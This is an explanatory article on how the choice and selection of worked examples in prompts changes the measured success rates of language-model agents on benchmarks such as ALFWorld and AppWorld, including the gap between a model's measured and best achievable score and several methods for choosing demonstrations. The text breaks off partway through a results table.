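# How the choice of worked examples in the prompt changes the measured performance of language-model agents

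## What does an agent's score measure, and what does a demonstration add?

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to choose actions in an environment, such as a web browser, a set of phone apps or a simulated kitchen, until a task ends. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an automatic checker. They usually report the success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes according to that checker. The success rate depends on both the model and the rest of the evaluator's setup, though readers tend to attribute it to the model alone. That setup often includes demonstrations, which are solved examples of similar tasks placed in the prompt before the new task. Swapping one set of examples for another can change the success rate by tens of percentage points without any change to the model. This makes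 it harder to use the score to rank two models or to judge whether a model can do something dangerous.

### One task from start to finish

The standard design for such agents comes from *ReAct*, by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). The model writes thoughts, which are free-form reasoning about the task, and actions, which are commands. The surrounding program executes each action, adds the result (the observation) to the record, and prompts the model again with the longer record. A thought changes only what the model reads at the next step, not the environment.

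Yao and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld, a household simulator with a text interface that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built. The agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1" and reads a sentence in reply, or "Nothing happens" if the command fails. ALFWorld has six types of task: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. It has 3,553 training tasks and a test set of 134 tasks in rooms that do not appear in training.

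One of the test tasks is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The simulator first lists what is in the room: six cabinets, three countertops, three drawers, a fridge, a sink and so on. In its first thought, the agent splits the task into finding a knife, cleaning it at the sink and putting it down. In another, it lists likely places for a knife and decides to check them one at a time. It goes to cabinet 1 and reads that there is a bowl on it. Cabinet 2 is closed, and the agent moves on without opening it. After checking six cabinets, three drawers and a countertop, it reaches countertop 2, where the observation mentions a knife. It takes the knife, goes to the sink, cleans the knife, goes to countertop 1 and puts it there, with a short thought before each new stage. The attempt takes sixteen actions and five thoughts. The full record of such an attempt is called a trajectory.

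The agent took this way of working from worked examples. Yao and colleagues wrote trajectories by hand for each type of task and placed two of them in the prompt. One of those for cleaning tasks is about putting a clean lettuce on a dining table. Its opening thought matches the knife agent's except for the nouns. The agent also repeats the example's odd grammar, writing "Now I find a knife (1)" where the example has "Now I find a lettuce (1)".

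Where the demonstration sits is easiest to see in a prompt that Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, print in full. Their agent runs errands in AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, and the sample task is to request $13 from a friend on the payment app Venmo. The prompt opens with a general description of the setup and of how to look up the apps' commands. Next comes a slot for demonstrations. After it come the user's name and contact details, the actual task, and a list of guidelines. The agent's own growing record follows at the end. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues, the model produces its next thought r and action a by sampling from

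(rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | c, hₜ)

where c is the context (instructions, demonstrations, task) and hₜ is the record of thoughts, actions and observations up to step t. Because c is present at every step, the demonstrations bear on every choice the agent makes, including the last one. (Some methods go further and swap in fresh examples at each step.)

In in-context learning, the model uses such examples to do a new task without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. In the simplest case, the prompt contains k question-answer pairs followed by a new question. When k = 0, the model has only instructions, and researchers call this zero-shot. For an agent, the "answer" in each pair is a trajectory or part of one.

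### The score as a function of the setup

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the usual scoring rule. An attempt earns 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and an agent that runs out of steps gets 0. Partial progress earns nothing. For a model M, a setup e and a benchmark B with n tasks, the measured score is then the mean

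S(M, e, B) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where pᵢ is the chance that M under setup e completes task i. With one run per task, each pᵢ in the estimate is simply 0 or 1.

Yao and colleagues' results show why the setup belongs in the formula. They had three handwritten trajectories for each type of task and tried all six ordered pairs. The model (Google's PaLM-540B), the instructions and the 134 test tasks stayed the same. The success rate ranged from 48% to 71%, with an average of 57%. The model completed about 31 more tasks with the best prompt than with the worst, and the prompts differed only in the choice and order of examples that the same people had written for the same purpose.

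Yao and colleagues describe their method as robust to the choice of prompt because its worst result, 48%, still beat the best result of a rival method without thoughts, 45%. That seems fair as a comparison of two prompting methods, but it is much less reassuring to someone who wants to know how good PaLM-540B is at household tasks, since 48% and the method's best result, 71%, are both valid answers.

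Evaluators use the word elicitation for everything they do, short of building a new model, to bring out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists careful prompts, access to tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and programs that guide the model through a task or set several copies of it to criticise each other. AISI puts the possible gains on a level with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The elicitation gap is how much of this an evaluation left on the table:

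gap = [ max over e′ in E of S(M, e′, B) ] − S(M, e, B)

Here e is the setup the evaluator used, and E is a set of setups the evaluator could have used. The gap is undefined until E is specified. For example, Gupta and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on 168 AppWorld tasks. It completed 35.1% of them zero-shot, 50.6% with one fixed, handwritten demonstration, and 65.8% with pairs of demonstrations that a selection method picked to suit each task. If E contains only the first two setups, the zero-shot gap is 15.5 points. If E also includes the third, the gap for the same zero-shot run is 30.7 points.

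Enlarging E can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a gap measured over a few setups is a lower bound on the gap over any larger set that includes them. Sampling noise complicates this. A success rate near 60% on 134 tasks has a standard error of about four points as an estimate of the success rate on tasks of that kind in general. The best of six such scores will usually be a little above that setup's true success rate, so an evaluator who picks the best setup and reports its score on the same tasks will usually overstate the gap somewhat.

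Published figures called elicitation gaps often measure something other than the gap defined above. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds, the programs that run the loop around the model, on a benchmark of general-assistant questions and measured the difference between the best and worst scores. That is the gap as defined above for an evaluator who happened to use the worst of the three. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the difference was 28 points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, and 14 points when those runs counted as failures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was only 6 points. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) use "publication elicitation gap" to mean the distance between the models that academic papers test and the best ones available at the time. They also point out the underlying problem, which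 is that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Demonstrations are one part of the setup

The setup e also includes the instructions, the tools, the step limit, the number of retries and the way the program trims a record that has grown too long. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, in a standardised harness (much the same as a scaffold) and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Budgets also affect the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) combined larger token budgets with repeated submission in a single simple scaffold, and describes even those results as a conservative lower bound.

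The harness's effect is not always large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three harnesses. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two, which the paper describes as the exception. So a large gap between harnesses on one benchmark is poor evidence for a large gap on another, and the same is true of gaps between demonstrations.

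Evaluators can also use demonstrations without meaning to. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that smolagents, a software library for building agents, includes worked examples in its standard prompt. An evaluator who uses such a library is not running the model zero-shot, even if they add no examples of their own.

### What a demonstration can convey

A longer step limit only gives the agent more steps, whereas a demonstration can help in several different ways. The success rate does not show which of them made the difference.

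A demonstration can convey the output format. The lettuce example contains the exact command "put lettuce 1 in/on diningtable 1". ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for both badly worded and impossible commands, so an agent with the right idea but the wrong phrasing can't tell from the reply what went wrong. These failures have little to do with whether the model can plan a household chore, which is what most people want to know. An example that removes them makes the score a better measure of that ability, and it's hard to see an objection to including one.

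A demonstration can convey facts about the environment, for instance that an object only gets clean if the agent is at the sink. Gupta and colleagues tell the agent in their prompt that the apps' commands stay the same as in the example, so it need not look them up again, but that the example's email addresses and access tokens no longer work. A capable model can fail because it lacks such facts. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated office software, every model completed between 0% and 8% of tasks with bare instructions, and 39% to 63% once the prompt included written guidance on the tools and on how to work. Between 39% and 65% of the bare runs stopped within three steps. *ClawsBench* calls the low score an "information floor, not a capability floor". The guidance consisted of written notes, not solved examples, but a trajectory can supply much of the same information.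 Whether it should depends on the agent's intended use. A new employee would have the manual, so a fair test of an agent for the same job probably includes it.

A demonstration can also show the model a procedure, such as finding the object, taking it, cleaning it, putting it down, and noting after each stage what comes next. How to interpret the score then depends on the claim it is meant to support. The example is a legitimate part of the test if the claim is that the model can finish chores of this sort once somebody has shown it how. But it supplies part of what the model was supposed to work out if the claim is that the model can do an unfamiliar chore without being shown. Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities mostly care about the first, weaker claim, because a person who wants to misuse a model can supply a procedure too.

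At the extreme, a demonstration can give the agent the answer. Suppose the prompt had included a trajectory from the same kitchen, with the knife on countertop 2. The agent could have skipped the search and repeated the last few commands. Because the checker tests where the knife ends up, the attempt would have counted as a full success, and the score would have measured copying. There is no sharp line between demonstrating a procedure and giving the answer. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on ALFWorld mainly to the close similarity between the examples and the test tasks.

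One trajectory usually carries several of these at once, and deleting part of the example and rerunning the benchmark can help separate them. When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from their demonstrations and kept the commands and observations, the best success rate fell from 71% to 45%. The drop may not come only from the missing information, because a model that sees no thoughts in its examples also writes none of its own, and so loses the benefit of reasoning along the way. On the knife task, this version of the agent found the knife sooner, but then issued the cleaning command while still at a countertop, read "Nothing happens", and repeated the same loop of commands until the attempt ended. The lettuce example in its prompt showed a trip to the sink immediately before the cleaning command, but the model did not use that information.

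## How are demonstrations chosen, for a whole task or for each step?

Yao and colleagues wrote examples by hand for each type of task in their ALFWorld experiments, so they needed no algorithm to choose demonstrations. This stops working when nobody has sorted the tasks into types, or when the demonstration pool (the stored collection of solved examples) holds hundreds of trajectories and the prompt has room for two. A program then has to choose without knowing how to solve the new task. Methods differ mainly in which texts the program compares and how often it compares them.

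### Scoring each candidate separately

The standard method is ranking-based selection, which scores every candidate in the pool by its similarity to the new task and puts the k highest-scoring candidates in the prompt. The score usually compares only the task descriptions, because the new task has no solution yet, but the prompt also includes the trajectory for each chosen description.

Most programs measure similarity with embeddings. An embedding is a vector, typically of several hundred numbers, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a text. Encoders learn to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity compares those directions:

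cos(x, z) = r(x) · r(z) / (‖r(x)‖ ‖r(z)‖)

Here x is the description of the new task, z is the candidate's description, and r(x) and r(z) are their embeddings. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Details get lost when a single vector represents the whole description. In *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023) give the example of a calendar assistant that turns requests into commands and is asked to add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow. The nearest candidates are two almost identical requests to meet Jim tomorrow. Neither contains the command for looking up somebody's manager, which is the only hard part of the request.

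BERTScore-recall keeps one vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For each token of the new task, the program finds the most similar token in the candidate, and then it adds up these best matches with weights:

BSR(x, z) = Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · maxⱼ (xᵢ · zⱼ)

Here xᵢ and zⱼ are the token vectors, and the weights w(xᵢ) add up to 1. The weights can be equal or higher for rarer words, and this choice made no consistent difference in the experiments. The measure is called "recall" because it sums over the tokens of the new task, so a candidate loses points for lacking something the new task mentions, but not for containing extra material. Summing over the candidate's tokens instead gives precision, which penalises extra material.

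Gupta, Gardner and Singh compared these measures on 15 datasets with seven models from 2021 to 2023. None of the models acted as an agent. In most of the harder tasks, the model saw eight examples and had to translate a sentence into a formal command. With OpenAI's Codex, average accuracy on these translation tasks was 20.7% with random examples, 53.4% with cosine similarity and 61.2% with BERTScore-recall. BERTScore-precision gave 54.3%, so most of recall's gain over cosine similarity came from measuring how well the candidate covers the new task, rather than how well the new task covers the candidate.

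### Choosing examples that complement each other

A better similarity measure does not solve the problem of duplicates. Ranking scores each candidate as if it were going to be alone in the prompt, so two near-copies of the same useful example both score highly and both go in. Set selection scores the whole group. In Set-BSR, the version by Gupta, Gardner and Singh, each token of the new task gets its best match from anywhere in the set Z:

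Set-BSR(x, Z) = Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · max over z in Z of [ maxⱼ (xᵢ · zⱼ) ]

An invented example shows the difference. An agent has to log in to a payment app, find a contact and request money. The three needs have equal weight, and the prompt has room for two of these three candidates:

| Candidate | Log in | Find contact | Request money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| D2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
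| D3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Ranking selects D1 and D2. Their joint coverage is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.60, the same as for D1 alone, so D2 takes up half the space and adds no coverage. Set selection selects D1 and D3, with coverage (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.87, even though D3 has the lowest score of the three.

With three candidates, a program can try every pair, but with 44,000, the size of the largest pools in these experiments, there are more than 10³² ways to choose eight. The program therefore uses a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and in each round adds the candidate that raises coverage the most. In the example, it takes D1 first (0.60). Adding D2 would then not raise coverage, while adding D3 would raise it by 0.27, so it takes D3. If no remaining candidate raises coverage and the prompt still has room, the algorithm keeps what it has chosen and begins a second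 cover from scratch. The computation grows with the product of the number of examples wanted, the size of the pool, and the length of the new task. Selection took tens of milliseconds per task for most of the datasets.

The greedy algorithm works reasonably well because coverage is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. Formally, if set A is part of set B, then adding a candidate z to A helps at least as much as adding it to B:

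f(A ∪ {z}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {z}) − f(B)

Set-BSR satisfies this inequality because each token's score does, and adding up the tokens with positive weights preserves it. If a token's best match scores m in A and c in z, adding z to A raises the token's score by c − m when c is larger than m, and by nothing otherwise. B contains everything in A, so the token's best match in B scores at least m, and adding z to B raises the token's score by no more than adding z to A does.

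Gupta, Gardner and Singh cite a theorem that Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978. For submodular functions that start at zero and never fall as the set grows, the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible set of the same size. To see why, suppose the best set has k members and the greedy set still falls short of its value by some gap. Adding all k members would close the gap, so by diminishing returns at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best set's value, which is less than 1/e of that value.

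This guarantee is weak. In the example, 63% of the best coverage is 0.55, and even the wasteful pair D1 and D2 reaches 0.60. The guarantee also applies to coverage, not to the success rate. If the model can already request money correctly, adding D3 raises coverage without raising the success rate.

Selecting examples for coverage raised scores in some experiments and lowered them in others. The largest gain came on calendar requests that combine two skills, such as creating an event and looking up a manager, when the pool contained only 32 examples that combined them. On these requests, Codex scored 11.9% with cosine similarity, 31.5% with BERTScore-recall and 61.2% with Set-BSR. On school mathematics problems, set selection made almost no difference (67.4% against 68.1% for ranking by BERTScore-recall). On judging whether a film review is positive, a much smaller model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, scored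 90.9% with ranking, 86.9% with random examples and 61.5% with Set-BSR. Gupta, Gardner and Singh point out that the algorithm selects examples only for how well they cover what is still uncovered, so it can pick one that matches a stray word and is otherwise irrelevant.

Agent tasks usually combine several operations, so they are more like the calendar requests than the film reviews. Gupta and colleagues later used the same measures on AppWorld to choose whole trajectories by their task descriptions. But trajectories are long, so the prompt had room for only one or two. Set-BSR is identical to BERTScore-recall when choosing one trajectory, and it beat ranking on AppWorld by about a point when choosing two.

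### Similar descriptions with different solutions

All of these measures assume that tasks with similar descriptions have similar solutions. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a web agent built on this assumption. Before each task, the agent embeds the task description with some context, finds the nearest entries in the pool by Euclidean distance (which gives the same order as cosine similarity when all vectors have the same length), and puts their whole trajectories in the prompt. It keeps the same trajectories until the task ends.

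The assumption held up on MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web pages with tasks such as entering a date or booking a flight. The program retrieved the three nearest entries and used the examples for the most common type of task among them. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the agent completed 99.2% of attempts across 64 types of task, although the pool covered only 48 of them. Many of the other 16 resembled types in the pool, which lacked email forwarding, for example, but included other inbox tasks. Here, retrieval mostly served to recognise the type of task, which Yao and colleagues had done by hand.

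Retrieval helped much less on Mind2Web, which consists of recorded human sessions on real websites. The main score is the share of steps at which the agent's action matches the recorded one. Compared with fixed examples, retrieval raised GPT-3.5's score by 1.4 points for new tasks on familiar websites, 1.5 points for unfamiliar websites, and 0.2 points for unfamiliar domains, such as a new kind of business. The average distance between a task and its retrieved examples nearly doubled from the first group to the last. Zheng and colleagues got larger improvements from other changes, such as showing the model fewer page elements and writing the examples as full trajectories.

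Even when the pool contains examples close to the task, they can mislead the model. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the model has to plan how to restack blocks. In a pile of 100 blocks, with b1 at the top and b100 at the bottom, the instructions to pick up b1 and to pick up b100 differ by one word. Picking up b1 takes a single move, while picking up b100 requires moving the other 99 blocks out of the way first.

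Zhao and colleagues chose examples for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, in three ways: at random, by similarity of task description, and by similarity of plan. The model had to write a complete plan without acting in an environment. Examples with similar plans beat random ones on all four problems tested. Examples with similar descriptions did worse than random ones on Blocksworld and on Minigrid, a puzzle about moving through a grid, and about the same on a Tetris-like puzzle. They worked well only in Logistics, a delivery problem in which the objects largely determine the actions (for example, the only way to travel between two airports is to fly). Zhao and colleagues measured the similarity of descriptions by counting shared tokens, so a good encoder might have done better.

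Their measure of plan similarity ignores the objects and compares only the sequence of actions:

Sim(A, B) = L² / (|A| · |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two plans, and L is the length of the longest run of consecutive actions they share. For example, suppose one plan is unstack, put down, pick up, stack, and the other is unstack, put down, unstack, put down, pick up, stack. The plans have lengths 4 and 6 and share a run of 4, so their similarity is 16/24, or 0.67. The plans involve different blocks, but this doesn't affect their similarity.

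A new task has no plan yet to compare with those in the pool. The comparison of descriptions and plans ranked examples by the reference solution, which tests the idea but requires knowing the answer. For actual use, Zhao and colleagues propose GRASE-DC, which has the model draft a plan with random examples, ranks the pool by similarity to that draft, and then prompts the model again with the most similar examples. This ranking alone raised accuracy from 43% to 58% on Blocksworld, from 58% to 64.3% on Minigrid, from 5.7% to 16% on the Tetris-like puzzle and from 20.7% to 26% on Logistics.

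A further stage limits duplicates, much as Set-BSR does. It discards candidates whose similarity to the draft is less than one standard deviation above the pool's average, and always keeps the few that are more than three standard deviations above it. It then groups the rest by similarity to each other and takes at most two from each group. With this stage, the gain over random examples reached roughly 11 to 40 points, depending on the problem.

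The drafts did not have to be correct to be useful. With one or four examples on Blocksworld, ranking examples by their similarity to the model's own draft worked better than ranking them by their similarity to the reference plan. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the draft often takes a workable approach but fails because of a small mistake, such as forgetting to put down a block. Examples that take the same approach show how to avoid the mistake, whereas the reference plan may take a different approach.

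Many agents can't write such a draft. The agent that searched the kitchen for a knife couldn't know in advance how many cupboards it would have to check. An evaluator could treat a failed first attempt as the draft, but the agent would then have had two attempts, so its score couldn't be fairly compared with that of an agent that had one.

### Choosing again at every step

The thought an agent writes before it acts contains some information about its solution. *TRAD* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses that thought to look up new examples at every step. First, a language model writes a thought for each step of each trajectory in the pool. These thoughts are usually good because the model can see which action came next. When the agent runs, the program retrieves whole trajectories, as in *Synapse*, to help the agent write its current thought. The program then compares that thought with all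 the stored thoughts by cosine similarity and retrieves the best-matching steps from different trajectories. The agent chooses its action with those steps in the prompt instead of the whole trajectories.

In one of their cases from Mind2Web, the task is to look up the pollutants of New York City, and the agent should type "New York" into a text box. Retrieval by task description finds three trajectories that involve New York, but in two of them the user sets the city by clicking. With those examples, the agent gets the step wrong. Retrieval by thought finds steps in which the user types, and the agent then types the right text even though its own thought was mistaken.

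A single step is a weak example out of context, so Zhou and colleagues add neighbouring steps from the same trajectory and mark each one's position relative to the retrieved step. They also show the agent a few of its own previous steps in the same format. On Mind2Web with GPT-3.5-turbo, the agent matched 28.0% of recorded steps with the full method. Without the neighbouring steps it matched 24.5%, less than the 26.6% it matched with *Synapse*-style whole trajectories. Steps after the retrieved one helped more than steps before it, perhaps because the thought already summarizes what has happened so far.

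The ALFWorld tests used GPT-4 with two examples and three runs per method. The average success rate was 89.8% with random trajectories, 90.6% with fixed handwritten ones, 93.8% with trajectories retrieved by task description, and 96.8% with steps retrieved by thought (TRAD). The agent wrote thoughts in all four cases. Each of the last two improvements amounts to about four of the 134 tasks. The worst TRAD run (94.8%) beat the best run with any other method (94.0%), so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the result. But all the runs used the same 134 tasks, so they don't show that the advantage would hold on other household tasks. TRAD's prompts are also shorter than those with whole trajectories, which may explain some of the gain.

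Gupta and colleagues tried a similar method on AppWorld, but kept the whole trajectories in the prompt and added the steps to them. Their program uses BERTScore-recall to find up to two stored thoughts that resemble the current one, ignoring any that score under 0.85. For each match, it takes the step containing that thought and the next step. It puts these snippets at the end of the prompt, because language models tend to give more weight to recent text, and removes them after one step.

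### DICE and its causal argument

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, also choose new examples at every step, but they derive their rule from a theory of why examples do harm. According to this theory, a demonstration contains both transferable knowledge, which also applies to the new task, and details that belong only to the old one. In the lettuce trajectory, the transferable knowledge is that things are cleaned at a sink, while the place where the lettuce was found is a detail of the old task.

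Wang and colleagues express this as a causal graph, E → D ← K → A. The transferable knowledge K influences both the demonstration D and the correct next action A, while the old task's details E influence only D. Because E and K both influence D, D is a "collider", and observing it makes its two independent causes informative about each other. For example, if a lawn is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler was probably on. When D is in the prompt, the model observes it, so E carries information about A through K, and the model may act on a connection that does not exist in the new task.

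The ideal demonstration would therefore convey as much as possible about the next action and as little as possible about anything else. *DICE* expresses this with mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. At step t, the program should choose the demonstration d with the smallest value of

J(d) = I(d; K_d) − β · I(K_d; Aₜ)

where K_d is the transferable knowledge extracted from d, Aₜ is the next action, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises an extract that retains too much of the original demonstration, and the second rewards an extract that helps to predict the action. For β = 1, the whole expression equals I(d; K_d | Aₜ), the information that the extract retains about the demonstration beyond what bears on the action. Wang and colleagues then borrow a theorem about trained classifiers. The generalisation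 gap, which is the difference between the average loss on new cases and on the n training cases, is at most of the order of

√( I(d; K_d | Aₜ) / n )

They conclude that their criterion provably improves the guarantee on performance.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The criterion lowers an upper limit on the gap, but the gap itself may not shrink. A small gap is also compatible with bad performance, since a system that fails equally on old and new cases has no gap. And the theorem concerns a classifier trained on many independent samples, whereas here a model with frozen weights reads a handful of trajectories.

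Nobody can compute J(d) directly, so *DICE* approximates it, and the approximations remove most of the theory:

- A small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, writes out the transferable knowledge in each demonstration. Wang and colleagues assume that I(d; K_d) is then the same for every demonstration, so the term drops out of the comparison. But this was the term that penalised details of the old task.
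- The agent has not chosen Aₜ yet. The same small model therefore reads the agent's record so far and writes out the knowledge that the current situation calls for, Kₜ, which takes the place of Aₜ.
- To estimate the mutual information between K_d and Kₜ, the program uses a formula called InfoNCE. It divides the exponential of the cosine similarity between K_d and Kₜ by the sum of the same quantity over the whole pool, and takes the logarithm. That sum is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest score is simply the one with the highest cosine similarity.

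The remaining method ranks demonstrations by cosine similarity, using generated summaries in place of task descriptions. The small model is instructed to leave out the old task's details, but the agent still receives the complete trajectory, including details such as the lettuce.

The method could still work well. Wang and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model that was already old when they published. They compared the method with KATE, which retrieves nearest neighbours by embedding, and EPR, which trains a separate model to choose examples.

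| Selection method | ALFWorld | HotpotQA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct baseline | 57.5% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| KATE, once per task | 58.2% | 34.7% | 30.5% |
| EPR, once per task | 60.3% | 36.5% | 30.1% |
| DICE, once per task | 61.2% | 36.3% | 31.3% |
| DICE, at every step | 67.9% | 41.4% | 35.0% |

The gains over the baseline are 10.4 points on ALFWorld, 9.3 on HotpotQA and 7.0 on WebShop, and most of them come from choosing demonstrations again at every step. When the program chose only once for each task, summaries beat ordinary nearest neighbours by 3.0, 1.6 and 0.8 points. The 3.0-point difference on ALFWorld is four tasks out of 134, and on HotpotQA the trained selector did slightly better. Choosing at every step added another 6.7, 5.1 and 3.7 points.

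This comparison doesn't test the theory, because it doesn't include a method that chooses examples at every step by the similarity of the agent's ordinary thoughts, without trying to separate transferable knowledge from the rest. TRAD comes close, but its results are for a different model and prompt. Without a side-by-side comparison, the results support changing the examples as the task proceeds, but they provide little evidence about whether the causal argument identifies the right ones.

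Wang and colleagues also report that, on HotpotQA, the agent did better in episodes where the chosen demonstrations had higher similarity scores. Similarity may not explain the difference, because questions that closely resemble others in the pool may also be easier. A more useful finding is that three selected demonstrations worked about as well as six random ones.

### Learning from the choices in demonstrations

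A trajectory also records what an expert chose at each step, and a program can learn from those choices without showing them to the model. Zhang, Tang and colleagues did this in *CB-Agent* (October 2026). Their program learns a rule for selecting the agent's next action, not for selecting demonstrations. A fixed set of demonstrations stays in the prompt to guide the agent's thoughts.

At each step, the program has a list of possible actions. In ALFWorld the environment supplies the list, and in environments where the agent can type anything, the program samples several suggestions from the model. It then gives action a in situation x a probability proportional to

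Q(a | x) · exp(α · φ(x, a))

Q(a | x) is based on the probability the model assigns to the action, corrected for the length of the command. The vector φ(x, a) describes the action in its context and comes from the last layer of the network. The program learns only the vector α and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It fits α to maximize the probability of the expert's actions in the demonstrations, with a penalty that keeps α small. The agent then takes the most probable action. It uses the same α for all tasks of one type.

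Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 model and took the expert trajectories from a larger Qwen3 model. On ALFWorld, two trajectories for each type of task were enough to fit the rule. With the 4-billion-parameter model, CB-Agent and an ordinary ReAct agent both had a success rate of 76.9%. CB-Agent did better than ReAct with the 8-billion-parameter model (78.4% versus 72.4%) and the 14-billion-parameter model (81.3% versus 78.4%). Other methods that change how the agent reasons did better than CB-Agent on ALFWorld at every size. On two other text environments, TextWorld and ScienceWorld, CB-Agent had the highest score at every size.

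To measure what the learned rule contributes, they also ran the program with α set to zero, so that only the model's own preferences counted. The rule added 10.4, 6.0 and 14.9 points on ALFWorld, from the smallest model to the largest. These figures overstate its practical value because, for the smallest and largest models, the version without the rule scored only about 66%, well below the ordinary agent. Much of the gain therefore only made up for a loss caused by the scoring procedure. The method also needs the network's internal vectors and the probabilities of whole commands. An evaluator who can reach a model only through a company's API usually can't get the vectors, and so can only choose what goes in the prompt.

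## How much did selection change the score on AppWorld?

Gupta and colleagues compared several of these selection methods on long agent tasks, using the same model and test tasks throughout. Less than a quarter of the best method's 30.7-point gain over zero-shot came from matching examples to the task. The rest came from including any example and from replacing a handwritten example with one of the agent's own successful attempts.

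### What AppWorld tests

AppWorld's nine apps include Gmail, Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, a phone and a file system. The agent controls them through 457 APIs, which are commands that a program can call to, for example, log in to Spotify or list the user's playlists. At each step, the agent writes a short piece of Python code. An interpreter runs the code, returns the output and keeps any variables for the next step. Two helper apps give the agent the user's account details and the documentation for each command.

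Each task has its own unit tests, small programs that inspect the apps' data after the agent has finished. They check that the agent made the changes the user asked for and no others, and that it gave the right answer if the task included a question. The agent has to pass every test, so an agent that requests $13 from the right friend but also sends a request to somebody else fails the task.

The tasks come from templates called scenarios, each with three variants. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which extends the benchmark, gives the example of buying a shirt on Amazon, where the colour and size differ between variants. The user and the app data can change too. An agent that solves one variant by luck, or by a shortcut that happens to work on one user's data, may therefore fail on the others.

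Gupta and colleagues used 90 training tasks and 57 development tasks to build their demonstration pool. (The original AppWorld paper lists 105 and 60, but *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) says the released benchmark contains only 90 and 57.) They tested the agent on two other sets. Test-N has 168 tasks that resemble the training tasks. Test-C has 417 harder tasks, some of which need apps that no training task uses. According to *TabAgent* (2026), a Test-C task averages 46.8 calls to 10.5 different APIs. The agent can make many calls in one step by writing a loop, so it needs far fewer steps than calls.

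### How the agent wrote its own examples

AppWorld supplies a checker for each training task, but no trajectory to use as a demonstration. Writing trajectories by hand for 147 tasks would take a long time, so Gupta and colleagues had the agent produce them:

1. The program takes an unsolved task and retrieves the most similar task that the agent has already solved, using cosine similarity between the descriptions.
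2. The agent attempts the unsolved task with that one trajectory in its prompt.
3. If the attempt passes all the unit tests, the program adds it to the pool. If not, the task waits for the next round.
4. The rounds continue until the agent has solved every task or reached a fixed number of rounds.

The pool starts empty, so the earliest attempts have no example. Each success then becomes available as an example for the next task, and it's especially useful for the other two variants of the same scenario. Retrying a task therefore gives the agent another chance and possibly a better example from the pool.

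The GPT-4o agent solved 141 of the 147 training tasks this way, or 96%. That figure isn't comparable with a test score, because the agent had several attempts at each task and the checker picked out the successful ones.

The 141 trajectories cover 48 scenarios, so the pool contains an average of nearly three variants of each. A program that ranks candidates separately and takes the top two will therefore often pick two variants of the same scenario, a duplication that set selection is meant to avoid.

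### The results on Test-N

Gupta and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a limit of 50 steps per task, and gave it zero, one or two examples. The fixed example was a handwritten trajectory from AppWorld's developers, and the others came from the pool. Besides the success rate, the researchers measured how often the agent solved the same task in repeated runs, and how often it solved all three variants of a scenario.

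| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved | Solved in repeated runs | All three variants solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One fixed, handwritten | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| One by cosine similarity | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| One by BERTScore-recall | 61.0% | 52.4% | 44.6% | 13.5 |
| Two random | 58.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 13.8 |
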